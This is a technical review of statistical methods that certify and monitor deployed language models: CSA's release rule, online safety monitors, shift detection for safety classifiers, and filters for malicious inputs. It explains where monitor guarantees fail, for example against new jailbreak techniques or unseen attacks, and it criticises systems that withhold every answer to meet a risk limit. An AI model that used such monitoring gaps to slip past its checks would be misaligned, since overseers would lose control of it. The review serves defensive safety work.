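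These figures don't fit the paper's own definitions. A system that takes 62 steps to bring its risk back to 20% has been above 20% for 62 steps, so it can't have had zero violations. Every row of the table has the same problem. The costs don't fit either. Adapting at every step adds 1 unit per step, so a total of 58 implies a stream of 58 steps, yet this method took 74 steps to recover. Lamaakal and colleagues may have counted violations per window or rescaled the costs, but without an explanation the results are weak evidence that the risk bound improves safety. None of the streams involved a language model.

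### SHIFT-JEV: certified abstention and gated updates

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which team should handle a support ticket. The model gives each option a probability, and a separate risk score predicts whether its top choice is wrong. The system answers only if this score is below a threshold.

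Saeed and colleagues certify the threshold with Learn then Test. They fit the risk score and propose thresholds on half of the calibration data, then test the thresholds from strictest to laxest on the other half. The guarantee covers selective risk, with a target of 10% and an error probability of 10%. At these levels, 22 answers, all correct, are enough to certify a threshold.

Each known kind of traffic has its own threshold. Inputs that match none of them, and all inputs after a drift alarm, get the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on the original data and the other on two datasets that stand in for a shift. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system hasn't seen, so for those they measure how often the error exceeds 10%.

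The measured error exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. It did so in 5 to 15 tests when the same certification used the model's highest option probability as the risk score, and in 9 to 14 with conformal prediction sets, where the model answers only if the set contains a single option. If the guarantee had applied to every test, then on average at most 2.7 of the 27 thresholds would have had a true risk above 10%. The measured error can also exceed 10% by chance, so these counts don't show how much of the excess came from the shifts.

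When labelled data from a new kind of traffic arrive, SHIFT-JEV trains an updated model but deploys it only if it passes a test on held-out examples. The test counts the examples that exactly one of the current and updated models gets right. If there are 20 such examples, the updated model must get at least 14 of them right. Since examples on which the models agree don't affect the test, labelling only those on which they disagree can save labels. The updated model must also lose no more than five percentage points of accuracy on stored examples from earlier traffic. Each update is compared with the current model, so losses of a few points could add up over several updates.

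This gate limits the probability of accepting a useless update to 10% per candidate, and each round of training can produce two candidates. The gate tests for a gain in accuracy, so passing it doesn't certify that risk is at most α. After an update, the full system recertifies the thresholds for each kind of traffic.

With the gate in place, SHIFT-JEV reached 70.5% accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and beat every baseline in all three runs. On the larger Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below the baselines, which Saeed and colleagues attribute to the cautious gate. Their ablations suggest that most of the accuracy gains came from replaying old examples during training, with stronger protection of earlier behaviour when needed.

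### When a certificate expires

SHIFT-JEV changes its threshold when it detects a shift, but a certificate can also lapse through gradual, undetected drift. Trakas and colleagues add a buffer to their robot certificates that gives each one an explicit expiry condition. The buffer allows for errors in the robot's model of its own movement, and a smaller buffer lets the robot take a more direct route.

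In one setting, the error may exceed the margin with a probability of at most 30%, and the certified level is 25%. The controller may use the certificate only while it can show that the probability has risen by at most five percentage points since the test. Its bound on the rise depends on how far the robot's state and controls have moved from those during the test and how much outside disturbances may have changed. Because the test doesn't show when the risk was low, the controller assumes the least favourable moment. If the bound exceeds five points, the certificate lapses, but it becomes usable again if the robot returns to similar conditions. When no certificate is usable, the controller falls back on a large margin already known to be safe.

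To replace lapsed certificates, the controller starts new tests at regular intervals and runs them in parallel on the same observations. As in Drift2Act, each later test gets a smaller share of δ. For a language model with a 1% target and δ = 5%, the first test would need about 370 clean prompts, the tenth 785 and the fifty-second 1,040. With weekly renewal, a test started after a year would therefore need almost three times as many clean prompts as the first.

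Trakas and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze with the permitted probability set at 30%. Adaptive conformal inference, which controls only the long-run average, exceeded this limit at some point in 99.5% of runs. The certified controllers never exceeded it. But with crude bounds on drift, certificates lapsed so quickly that the average margin was 97% of the fallback. Tighter bounds reduced it to 52%. Certifying 20% instead of 25% gave certificates ten points of slack. This lowered the average margin to 82% with the crude bounds but raised it to 61% with the tighter ones, because a stricter level takes longer to certify.

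An operator of a language model could set an expiry date in the same way. In the earlier example, the operator promised 1% but certified 0.8%. If risk rises by at most 0.05 percentage points a day, that certificate lasts four days. The four days run from the start of the test, because the risk may have been below 0.8% only then. If collecting the 373 clean prompts takes two days, the operator can use the result for the remaining two and must start the next test by the time the current one finishes. In the maze, the limit on drift came from known physics and assumed bounds on the disturbances. Language model traffic has no comparable limit, because a new jailbreak can spread within hours and raise the failure rate by more than 0.2 percentage points before the four days are over.

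## Certifying released answers while the model is being updated

Users can send a deployed model new jailbreaks, and a developer who keeps training the model also changes how it answers. Khosravi and Huo designed Conformal Selective Acting (CSA) for models that are updated in this way. Their example is a hospital that runs its own clinical assistant, a version of the medical model Med42-8B, and retrains it every week on its own cases. A contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The limit applies at every moment and to this hospital's traffic alone, so the hospital can't show compliance with a long-run average or with data pooled from other hospitals.

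The contract limits selective risk as measured by the check, so an answer that passes the check but harms a patient doesn't count as a failure.

If the check runs fast enough, the hospital can check every draft and withhold those that fail, so it doesn't need a certificate. CSA is useful only when the verdict comes after the decision to release. Its pseudocode puts the release decision before the verdict, and in the experiments the verifier compares each answer with an answer key, which no operator would have at the time of release.

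### From a confidence score to a release rule

1. The model answers each question five times, and the most common answer becomes the draft. The score is the share of the five that disagree with the draft, so a low score means high confidence. The operator recalibrates the scores on held-out data with isotonic regression, which fits a failure rate that never falls as the score rises.
2. The operator fixes a grid of m thresholds in advance. A threshold q would release every draft with a score of at most q. Unlike in the earlier release filters, a higher threshold is therefore more permissive.
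3. When the verdict arrives, the operator computes an excess-risk increment for each threshold. It is 0 if the threshold would have withheld the draft, −α if it would have released a draft that passed, and 1 − α if it would have released one that failed.
4. Each threshold has its own betting wealth, which starts at 1. The operator multiplies it by 1 − bet × increment.
5. A threshold earns a certificate when its wealth reaches 2m/δ.
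6. For the next question, the system uses the most permissive certified threshold. If no threshold has a certificate, it withholds the draft.

The increment in step 3 makes this a test of selective risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that selective risk is harder to control than ordinary risk because it is a ratio whose denominator, the number of released answers, is random. CSA avoids the ratio because the expected increment is at most 0 exactly when the failure rate among the answers that q releases is at most α.

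The requirement in step 5 is a Bonferroni correction. Khosravi and Huo use 15 thresholds and allot half of δ = 10% to this step, so the wealth must reach 15/0.05 = 300. By Ville's inequality, the wealth for a threshold that is unsafe throughout has at most a 1 in 300 chance of reaching that level, so the chance that this happens for any of the 15 is at most 5%.

### Four rounds by hand

Under the hospital's 5% limit, the largest bet that CSA allows is 1/(2 × 0.95), or 0.526. At that bet, a draft that passes multiplies the wealth by 1.026 and one that fails multiplies it by 0.5. The table tracks three thresholds, using raw scores for simplicity.

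| Round | Score | Verdict | Wealth at q = 0 | Wealth at q = 0.2 | Wealth at q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 1.026 | 1.026 | 1.026 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Fail | 1.026 | 1.026 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Pass | 1.026 | 1.053 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0 | Pass | 1.053 | 1.081 | 0.541 |

The failure in round 2 counts only against q = 0.4, because the two stricter thresholds would have withheld that draft. At this rate, a threshold needs 220 passes in a row to reach 300, and each failure adds about 27 to the number of passes required.

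The assistant releases nothing during these four rounds, but the operator still collects verdicts on all the drafts. If the hospital checked only released answers, an assistant that started with no certificates would never release anything unless it had calibration data beforehand.

The operator can also check a random share of drafts and weight each verdict by the inverse of that share. In a test on MATH, a set of competition math problems, checking a tenth of the drafts delayed the first certificate from round 70 to round 705, so it saved no labels. CSA exceeded its 40% limit in one of 20 replications when the operator checked every draft and in six when the operator checked a tenth.

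### Small bets at strict limits

CSA normally bets less than the maximum. It estimates the safety margin from the average increment so far and bets that margin divided by (1 − α)². The average increment can't fall below −α, so with a 5% limit the bet never exceeds 0.05/0.9025, or about 0.055. Each pass then multiplies the wealth by only 1.0028, and a threshold needs about 2,060 passes in a row instead of 220.

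If 2% of the answers under a threshold fail, this rule needs about 5,800 such answers on average to certify the threshold. A fixed bet of 0.526 would need about 490, and the best possible bet about 470. The gap is much smaller at looser limits. In a simulation with a 30% limit, the rule certified thresholds after an average of 337 rounds, compared with 317 for a fixed bet of 0.5.

Khosravi and Huo describe CSA's certification time as rate-optimal. Let η be the safety margin, which is the share of drafts under the threshold multiplied by the gap between α and their failure rate. For a suitable fixed bet and one threshold's error probability δ′, they prove that the expected time to certification is at most

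4(ln(1/δ′) + 1)/η².

They also prove that no method can improve on the order ln(1/δ′)/η², and claim that the adaptive bet achieves it. Halving the margin therefore roughly quadruples the time. But the order leaves out a factor that depends on α. For small margins, the lower bound is roughly 2α(1 − α) × ln(1/δ′)/η², which at a 5% limit is about a fortieth of the upper bound. In the 2% example, with every draft under the threshold, the upper bound is 29,800 answers.

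### The bound on released answers

Let N be the number of answers released so far. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of them that failed is at most

α + ν + c₁√(L/N) + c₂L/N, where L = ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e),

and this holds at all times at once. The term ν is an allowance for drift, averaged over the released answers. Without drift, the bound approaches α as N grows. Only releases shrink it, so a system that withholds everything for a month gains nothing.

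The theorem doesn't give values for c₁ and c₂. If c₁ were 1 and c₂ were 0, then with δ = 10% the bound would be 11.6% after 1,000 released answers and 5.7% after 100,000, and it would hold with probability 80%. No system that ever releases an answer can guarantee what the contract actually requires, at most 5% at every moment, because the first answer might fail.

The bound rests on three assumptions.

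**Predictable updates.** The operator must fix each round's model, score and bets before seeing that round's verdict, which may influence only later rounds. If the hospital retrained halfway through a batch and then rescored drafts whose verdicts it already knew, the new scores could push known failures above the thresholds, and the wealth would grow through hindsight. An operator can enforce this assumption through the order in which the software runs its steps.

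The proof requires risk to rise with the score, so that a more permissive threshold never has a lower failure rate among its released answers. The most permissive safe threshold then separates the safe thresholds from the unsafe ones, and the proof tracks only that threshold. Isotonic regression gives the scores this property on held-out data, but a later update could break it, for example by making all of the model's sampled answers agree on a wrong dosage.

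**Limited drift within an epoch.** In the basic version of CSA, certificates are permanent, so the most permissive safe threshold must never become stricter. The multi-epoch version cancels all certificates on preset dates and resets each wealth to 1. The safe threshold then needs to hold only between restarts, and Khosravi and Huo tolerate a fall of one grid step during that time. Larger rises in risk must fit within the allowance ν.

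The proof also uses epochs that begin whenever the safe threshold falls, without a restart by the operator. Dividing time this way can't protect a running system, because the old certificate still applies after the threshold falls and the system keeps releasing answers under it.

### How earlier methods differ

Khosravi and Huo sort 12 earlier methods by the quantity they test, the kind of guarantee they give and how they choose a threshold. In their classification, none of the 12 methods guarantees selective risk at all times simultaneously. Methods that reweight old data give a guarantee at each moment separately, but not at all moments simultaneously.

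The most similar method is the active, anytime-valid one by Xu and colleagues, which also uses e-processes but controls marginal risk. On synthetic data with a 10% target, it kept marginal risk at 4.2% while 14.7% of the released answers failed. The classification of methods by risk type isn't always reliable. It lists conformal risk control under selective risk, whereas *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* places it among methods that bound the loss without selection.

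Another line of work starts from prediction intervals. Choosing online which cases to act on can break exchangeability between a chosen case and the calibration data. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) identifies errors in earlier claims to have corrected for this. *CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2025) controls the share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true value. In a simulated comparison with a 10% target, CAP's error was between 9.2% and 9.9%, and CSA's was between 1.7% and 3.4%. Khosravi and Huo present this as an improvement by a factor of 2.8 to 5.8. But both methods met the target, and the gap mostly reflects CSA acting on only 12.5% to 21.4% of cases.

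### 480 replayed streams

The largest experiment used recorded answers from fixed models on eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. Without a filter, between 5% and 34% of the answers failed. For each benchmark and each of six targets α from 5% to 30%, Khosravi and Huo ran ten replications, each with 30 shuffled passes through the same questions. They counted a violation if the running failure rate among released answers rose above α at any point after the first 500 releases.

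CSA had no violations in 480 streams. For the main comparison, Khosravi and Huo used the lowest target for each benchmark at which at least one of three fixed-threshold methods released any answers. At these targets, CSA released between 29% and 72% of answers, with failure rates from 2.6% to 20.3%. Five online baselines, including adaptive conformal inference, violated the limit in every replication. Conformal risk control had no violations but released nothing on six of the eight benchmarks.

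At the hospital's 5% limit, CSA released answers on only one benchmark, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and on none of the four medical ones. At 10% it released answers on three benchmarks, and at 15% on five. In total, it released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and target, so 150 of the 480 streams without a violation could not have had one.

The count also leaves out the early period that worries the hospital most, because the first 500 released answers can't produce a violation. Yet Khosravi and Huo argue that the guarantee must hold at every moment because of the harm that a cluster of failures among the first thousand released answers could cause.

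### Five models under live training

In each round of the second experiment, a model answered 100 new questions, and Khosravi and Huo then updated it by training a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, on the answers that had passed the check. The models gave 10,300 answers in total across the five settings.

| Benchmark and model | Answers recorded | Failures without a filter | Target | Share released by CSA | Failures among released |
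|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 800 | 51.2% | 40% | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| MedQA, Med42-8B | 2,000 | 28.7% | 25% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| HEAD-QA, Med42-8B | 4,000 | 28.5% | 30% | 90.9% | 27.2% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.2-3B | 2,000 | 19.0% | 15% | 64.7% | 10.1% |
| CaseHOLD, Saul-7B | 1,500 | 38.3% | 35% | 59.7% | 28.5% |

Khosravi and Huo report no violations in 100 replications, 20 for each setting. The targets are three to eight times the hospital's limit. On HEAD-QA, a medical licensing exam, the 30% target was above the model's unfiltered failure rate, and CSA released no answers at 20% or 25%.

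Khosravi and Huo trained each model only once, then built each of the 100 replications from five shuffled passes through the model's recorded answers. Shuffling mixes answers from early and late versions of the model. If an update had made the model worse, its failures would be spread across the stream instead of appearing together after the update. The violation counts therefore don't measure how well CSA works when the model changes.

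For MATH, Khosravi and Huo counted a violation only when the running failure rate exceeded the target α by more than an allowance that shrinks like 1/√N. After the first 500 releases, CSA's rate reached 57.7% in at least one replication, against a target of 40%, but CSA received no violations. A baseline with a fixed threshold never went above 44.4% but received 12. An allowance of that form can't produce both results. If it was at least 17.7 points after 500 or more releases, it would still have been over 7 points at the end of the baseline's stream, and the baseline never exceeded the target by more than 4.4 points. The two violation counts therefore aren't comparable.

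An average within the limit also hid differences between easy and hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the model alone was right 26% of the time. CSA released 6% of the model's answers at that level, and 49% of the released answers were wrong.

### 160 streams in adversarial order

In the third experiment, Khosravi and Huo used confidence scores to reorder recorded answers, for instance putting easy questions before hard ones. A permissive threshold can then be certified on the easy questions and release failures once the hard ones arrive. They tested four orders of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, at targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, and four orders of GSM8K at 5%. One MedQA order was random, so three of the 16 settings had no shift.

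| Method | Settings with a violation | Settings with nothing released | Violations in 160 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 | 135 |
| Release everything | 16 | 0 | 160 |

CSA released no answers in nine of the table's 16 settings. This contradicts the abstract, which describes CSA as the only one of the ten methods that both stays within the limit and releases some answers in every setting. CSA's average failure rate of 3.2%, the lowest of any method, counts those nine settings as 0%. Across the seven settings where it released answers, the average was about 7.3%.

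*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the goal of choosing a threshold as meeting a risk limit while answering as many queries as possible. A system that refuses everything meets the risk limit but answers no queries. Khosravi and Huo also use a weaker definition of non-refusal, which requires a method to release answers whenever a safe threshold exists. Under this definition, refusal is correct when the model has no safe threshold, which is how they explain the empty entries in their results for the 480 streams.

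That explanation fails for TAT-QA, a set of financial questions. With targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, CSA released about half of the answers, and 8.2% of them failed. With a target of 10%, it released nothing, even though a threshold with a failure rate of about 8% therefore existed. With its small bets, CSA would have needed about 15,000 answers under that threshold, and the stream contained about 8,500. With the best bet, it would have needed about 3,000. On HEAD-QA with a 25% target, CSA again released nothing, while a fixed threshold released 82% of answers with a failure rate of 24.0%.

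Khosravi and Huo also prove that if the safe threshold never becomes stricter, the number of releases CSA loses compared with always using the most permissive safe threshold has a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the stream. But the bound is very large, at about 26 million lost releases per threshold for the hospital with a margin of three percentage points.

These streams rearranged the questions but kept each model's answers fixed. The live experiment used changing models but shuffled their answers, so no reported violation count comes from a changing model whose answers arrived in their original order. The verifier was also deterministic in all three experiments, and Khosravi and Huo leave fallible judges to future work.

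### What survives an update

One part of the guarantee holds under online updates with no limit on drift. A threshold that is unsafe in every round, under every version of the model, has at most a δ/(2m) chance of being certified. The proof assumes only that the updates are predictable, not that the data are exchangeable, the score is well calibrated or the model improves.

A certificate alone can't support the promise about released answers, because it shows only that the threshold was safe at some point. Suppose a threshold has a failure rate of 3% for its first 5,000 released answers, and a weekly update then raises the rate to 10%. The certificate stays in force, and the running failure rate passes 5% only after another 2,000 released answers, about 200 of which have failed.

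The live data don't show that drift is small enough to rule this out. Over eight rounds of training on MATH, the model's accuracy moved between 40% and 56%, and the estimated safe threshold became stricter after three of the seven updates. The estimated rises in failure rate near that threshold add up to 0.40, which Khosravi and Huo treat as evidence that the total stays bounded, but eight rounds are too few to establish what happens over a year of updates. Each round had only 100 problems, so part of the movement is probably sampling error.

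If the hospital set a drift allowance of 0.40 for a single epoch, the bound for a 40% target would be at least 80%. The unfiltered model failed 51% of the time, so releasing every answer would satisfy that bound. Khosravi and Huo set the allowance to zero in their experiments.

They also suggest watching for a sustained rise of more than 20% in the score's calibration error, which may be an early sign that a certificate is out of date. They state no error probability for this warning, and they list restarts triggered by a change detector as future work.

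The hospital could instead restart CSA at every weekly update. The model would then stay fixed within each epoch, so only changes in the traffic could make a valid certificate unsafe. After each restart, the assistant would release nothing until CSA certified a threshold. Later epochs would need more evidence because their shares of δ are smaller. With a bet of 0.526, certification would take at least 213 passes in the first epoch and at least 517 in the fifty-second.

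With CSA's betting rule, certification takes at least 1,990 passes in the first epoch and about 2,490 in the second. Khosravi and Huo recommend epochs of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds and estimate that certification takes 100 to 400 rounds. At the hospital's 5% limit, an assistant that followed their recommendation would release almost nothing in its first epoch and nothing from the second onwards.

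## Calibrated safety monitors and classifiers under changing attacks

CSA waits for a complete draft before deciding whether to release it. A monitor that reads the answer as the model writes it can intervene earlier. Researchers call this "online" monitoring, but they also use "online" to describe keeping a guarantee valid over months of traffic. A monitor can do the first without the second, for example by checking every sentence of every conversation against a threshold that its operator calibrated on last year's attacks.

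### One threshold for a whole conversation

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer and colleagues study a simple monitor for a single output. A verifier gives the text so far a safety score after each step, which may be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ, which is the same at every step. The operator can then stop the model or call a human reviewer.

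The false-alarm risk is the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm on a safe output. The missed-detection risk is the probability that it never raises one on an unsafe output. A higher λ increases false alarms and reduces missed detections.

These repeated checks don't require an anytime-valid test, because the loss covers the whole output. An output sets off an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ, so the operator can calibrate on one number per output. Suppose the operator has 199 safe calibration conversations and accepts false alarms on 5% of safe traffic. Conformal risk control, which limits the average loss, sets λ at the tenth-lowest of the 199 minimum scores, so nine of the conversations cause false alarms. An exact binomial bound with δ = 10% would allow only five false alarms.

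To limit missed detections, the operator instead calibrates on unsafe conversations and picks the smallest λ that meets the target. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitor for language models that offers this guarantee. In their test on mathematics problems, the missed-detection rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

A monitor can meet a limit on false alarms and still miss many unsafe conversations. If 10% of conversations become unsafe and the monitor misses a fifth of those, 2% of all conversations end in harm without an alarm, whatever the false-alarm rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes the same point about a detector whose threshold is set using only safe inputs.

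### Comparison with e-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues compare their monitor with e-valuator, a sequential test that Sadhuka and colleagues published in 2025. The test estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed output than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1 divided by the permitted false-alarm rate, or 20 for a rate of 5%. If the ratio were known exactly, it would behave like a bettor's wealth, and Ville's inequality would limit false alarms.

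In practice the operator has to estimate it. For each step, they train a classifier to predict the probability f that the output will turn out correct. If π is the overall share of correct outputs, the estimated ratio is

(1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π).

The ratio reaches 20 when f falls to 31% for a model that is right 90% of the time, and when f falls to 1.7% for a model that is right 26% of the time. A variant, e-valuator-PAC, keeps the estimated ratio but sets the alarm level from the highest ratios that a further sample of successful outputs reached. Errors in the ratio then make the alarm less useful but don't invalidate the limit on false alarms.

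The comparison used three datasets. On MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%, and a separate model scored each step of their reasoning. Anthropic's red-teaming data contain conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and the classifier Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and a small model fine-tuned for this task scored them token by token.

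The false-alarm rates stayed within their limits, except that the original e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's answers. Its alarm there depends on very small values of f, so a slightly overconfident classifier could have caused the extra false alarms.

Neither approach consistently had more power, which is the share of unsafe outputs that a monitor detects. On MATH, e-valuator-PAC and the high-probability threshold performed about equally. On the red-teaming conversations, e-valuator-PAC did best, though its power with Llama Guard's scores stayed below 80%. On FineHarm, the single thresholds did best, with power close to 100%. The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step scores on Mistral's answers with the model's own token probabilities, power at a false-alarm limit of 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

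The single thresholds raised alarms earlier on all three datasets, and on MATH they did so after about half of the answer. But the average delay covers only the failures each monitor detected, so a monitor that misses the difficult cases can look faster than one that detects them late.

The guarantees for all the calibrated thresholds require the calibration and deployment conversations to be exchangeable. The steps within a conversation may depend on each other in any way, but each new conversation must come from the same source as the calibration conversations. If attackers adopt a new technique after calibration, the guarantee no longer holds, however often the monitor checks each conversation.

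### Releasing an answer after several revisions

Many AI systems generate a draft, score it with an evaluator such as a set of tests or another model, and revise it until the score is good enough. If the system releases the first draft that passes, each round gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, so the overall chance of an error grows with each round, as it does when an operator tests a new sample every month.

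Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, propose a stopping rule for such loops. They test the hypothesis that the current task is infeasible, meaning that this combination of generator and evaluator can't solve it reliably.

1. Before deployment, the operator collects a pool of wrong answers that the evaluator scored unusually highly.
2. In each round, the operator ranks the new draft's score against the pool. The resulting p-value is small if few of these failures scored as well.
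3. The operator converts the p-value into a factor that averages at most 1 if the task is infeasible, and multiplies the factors from all rounds.
4. The system releases the current draft when the product reaches 1/δ. If that never happens within the permitted number of rounds, it releases nothing.

The product is an e-process, so the system releases an answer to an infeasible task with probability at most δ. One standard conversion turns a p-value p into the factor 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.04 gives a factor of 2.5, and four such rounds in a row bring the product to 39, above the 20 needed for δ = 5%. To pass in a single round, a draft would need a p-value of at most 0.000625, which requires a pool of about 1,600 failures. The system can therefore release an answer after several moderately good scores, even when none of them would be sufficient alone.

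Cho and Sun derive a bound on the share of released answers that are wrong, which the 5% limit doesn't cover. The bound also depends on how many tasks are infeasible and how often the system releases answers to feasible ones. If 30% of tasks are infeasible, the system releases answers to 60% of the feasible ones, and 5% of those answers are wrong, the bound is 8.3%. It rises to 31% if 60% of tasks are infeasible and the system releases answers to only 20% of the feasible ones.

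The rule requires a pessimistic pool, but not exchangeable scores. On an infeasible task, the next score must be no more likely to rank highly than a score from the pool, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A generator that gets stuck could break this condition. Suppose it produces a wrong program that passes every visible test, and a tenth of the failures in the pool also passed every test. If the generator resubmits that program each round, every p-value is about 0.1 and the product exceeds 20 in the seventh round, although the later rounds add no information.

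In a test on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, Cho and Sun's rule released fewer wrong programs too early than rules that stop when confidence or the score looks good or stable. It still released answers to many of the tasks that the system eventually solved. The operator has to rebuild the pool after a change to the generator, the evaluator or the mix of tasks.

### Detecting a change in the classifier's scores

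An operator who runs a classifier for months also needs to know when its calibration data are out of date. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that needs no labels. The monitor compares the distribution of the classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It computes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold set from 50 streams without a shift.

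The experiment covered 800 configurations, which combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters each. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts from one of five sources:

- paraphrases of harmful requests
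- requests in a mixture of languages
- harmful passages inside long texts
- public jailbreak prompts
- prompts altered by an automated attack

Leong counts a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. By this standard the monitor succeeded in 694 configurations, or 86.8%. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the 106 failures were all false alarms. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one.

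No classifier was fastest on every shift. Using DeBERTa's scores, the monitor detected paraphrases after an average of 28 prompts and the automated attack after 37. Using Llama Guard's scores, it took an average of 70 and 28 prompts. An operator who tunes the monitor on one classifier or one kind of shift therefore can't assume the same delays with another.

An alarm can go off even when the classifier is as accurate as before. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would score them differently and set off the alarm. With the long texts, however, the monitor detected harmless wrapping, because the software cut each text to 1,000 characters and left only the wrapping in two thirds of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor avoids such alarms by tracking losses, but it needs labels.

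The false-alarm rates range from 2% to 9.5% depending on the classifier, but they apply to streams of only 500 prompts. At 2% per 500 prompts, the probability of at least one false alarm over 50,000 prompts would be 87% if each stretch of 500 were independent of the others. More varied harmless traffic, including code and creative writing, raised DeBERTa's rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. A new threshold based on this traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

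Leong also tried a betting test. If the average harmless score is known exactly, Ville's inequality limits the test's false alarms over any length of time. In a smaller comparison, the test detected all 120 shifts and raised no false alarms on 40 streams. When both methods had the same reference data, the betting test needed an average of 35.7 prompts to detect a shift, and the window method needed 27.5. However, the operator has to estimate the average harmless score, and in simulations, using an estimate raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%.

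### Why recalibration failed for some classifiers

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to recalibrate without new labels by reweighting the old calibration data to match the new prompts. It gives each prompt a prediction set, which may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. The system aims for 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the true label for 90% of prompts.

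The table gives coverage when public jailbreak prompts arrive. For the last column, Leong first compressed the classifier's internal representation of each prompt to 32 numbers.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting | After compression and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | No decline measured |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | Not reported |
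| Llama Guard | 89% | 54% | 56% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 89.5% |

To estimate the weights, the system trains a simple model to distinguish old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal representations of them. Each representation contains 768 numbers for the two small classifiers and about 4,000 for the other two. With so many numbers and only 300 calibration prompts, the simple model could separate old from new perfectly for every classifier except DeBERTa. In those cases, it classified every old prompt as unlike the new traffic, so every calibration prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave the calibration data almost unchanged, and the system gives no error message when this happens.

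Compression made perfect separation impossible and the weights somewhat informative again. With 64 numbers the problem returned for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it returned for Llama Guard too. Size can't fully explain the problem, because DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have representations of the same size and only Text-Moderation had it. Leong measured the benefit of compression only on the jailbreak prompts, so it is unknown for paraphrases, where the uncompressed method left Llama Guard with 19% coverage.

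Even the successful cases have no guarantee, because every calibration prompt was harmless and every new prompt was harmful. The correct labels therefore changed along with the inputs, and reweighting can't correct for that. Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained. DeBERTa's coverage of 98.5% may have come from sets that contained both labels, which would send many prompts to human review.

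### OSCS: limiting accepted attacks without examples

An operator who has labelled attacks can calibrate directly on the missed-attack rate, as Jawad and colleagues do for their judges, but no labelled examples exist for an attack that nobody has seen yet. *OSCS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) aims to limit accepted attacks without any malicious calibration examples. An existing detector scores each input. The system continually updates its estimate of the score distribution from incoming traffic and uses it to accept or reject each input immediately.

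The same group's offline method, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, shows how this kind of estimate works. The operator has a sample of clean inputs and a batch of traffic that mixes clean and malicious ones. The estimated probability that an input with score w is clean is

(share of clean traffic) × (density of w among clean inputs) / (density of w in all traffic).

If 80% of traffic is clean and a certain score is half as common among clean inputs as in all traffic, an input with that score has a 40% chance of being clean (0.8 × 0.5). *SAFER* accepts inputs from most to least likely to be clean, as long as the estimated share of malicious inputs among those accepted stays at or below α. If it accepts nine inputs that are each 99% likely to be clean and one that is 40% likely, the estimated malicious share is 6.9%.

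Both papers control a quantity they call the false acceptance rate. In *SAFER*'s formula, this is the malicious share of accepted inputs, not the share of attacks that get through. If a filter receives 800 clean and 200 malicious inputs and accepts all the clean ones and 40 of the malicious ones, its false acceptance rate is 4.8%, but 20% of the attacks get through. If 1% of traffic is malicious, a filter can accept everything and still meet a 10% target.

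Clean data and mixed traffic alone don't reveal how much of the traffic is clean, because a malicious input could score exactly like a clean one. Without malicious examples, the operator needs an assumption about the scores. *SAFER* assumes that no malicious input scores in the most clean-looking part of the range. The operator can then count the inputs in that part and infer how many clean ones there are in total.

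Suppose a tenth of clean inputs fall in that part of the range, and the operator finds that 80 of 1,000 inputs score there. The operator then estimates that 800 are clean. If 20 of the 200 malicious inputs score there too, the count rises to 100 and the operator concludes that all 1,000 are clean. Every estimated probability of being clean then rises by a quarter, so the filter accepts more attacks.

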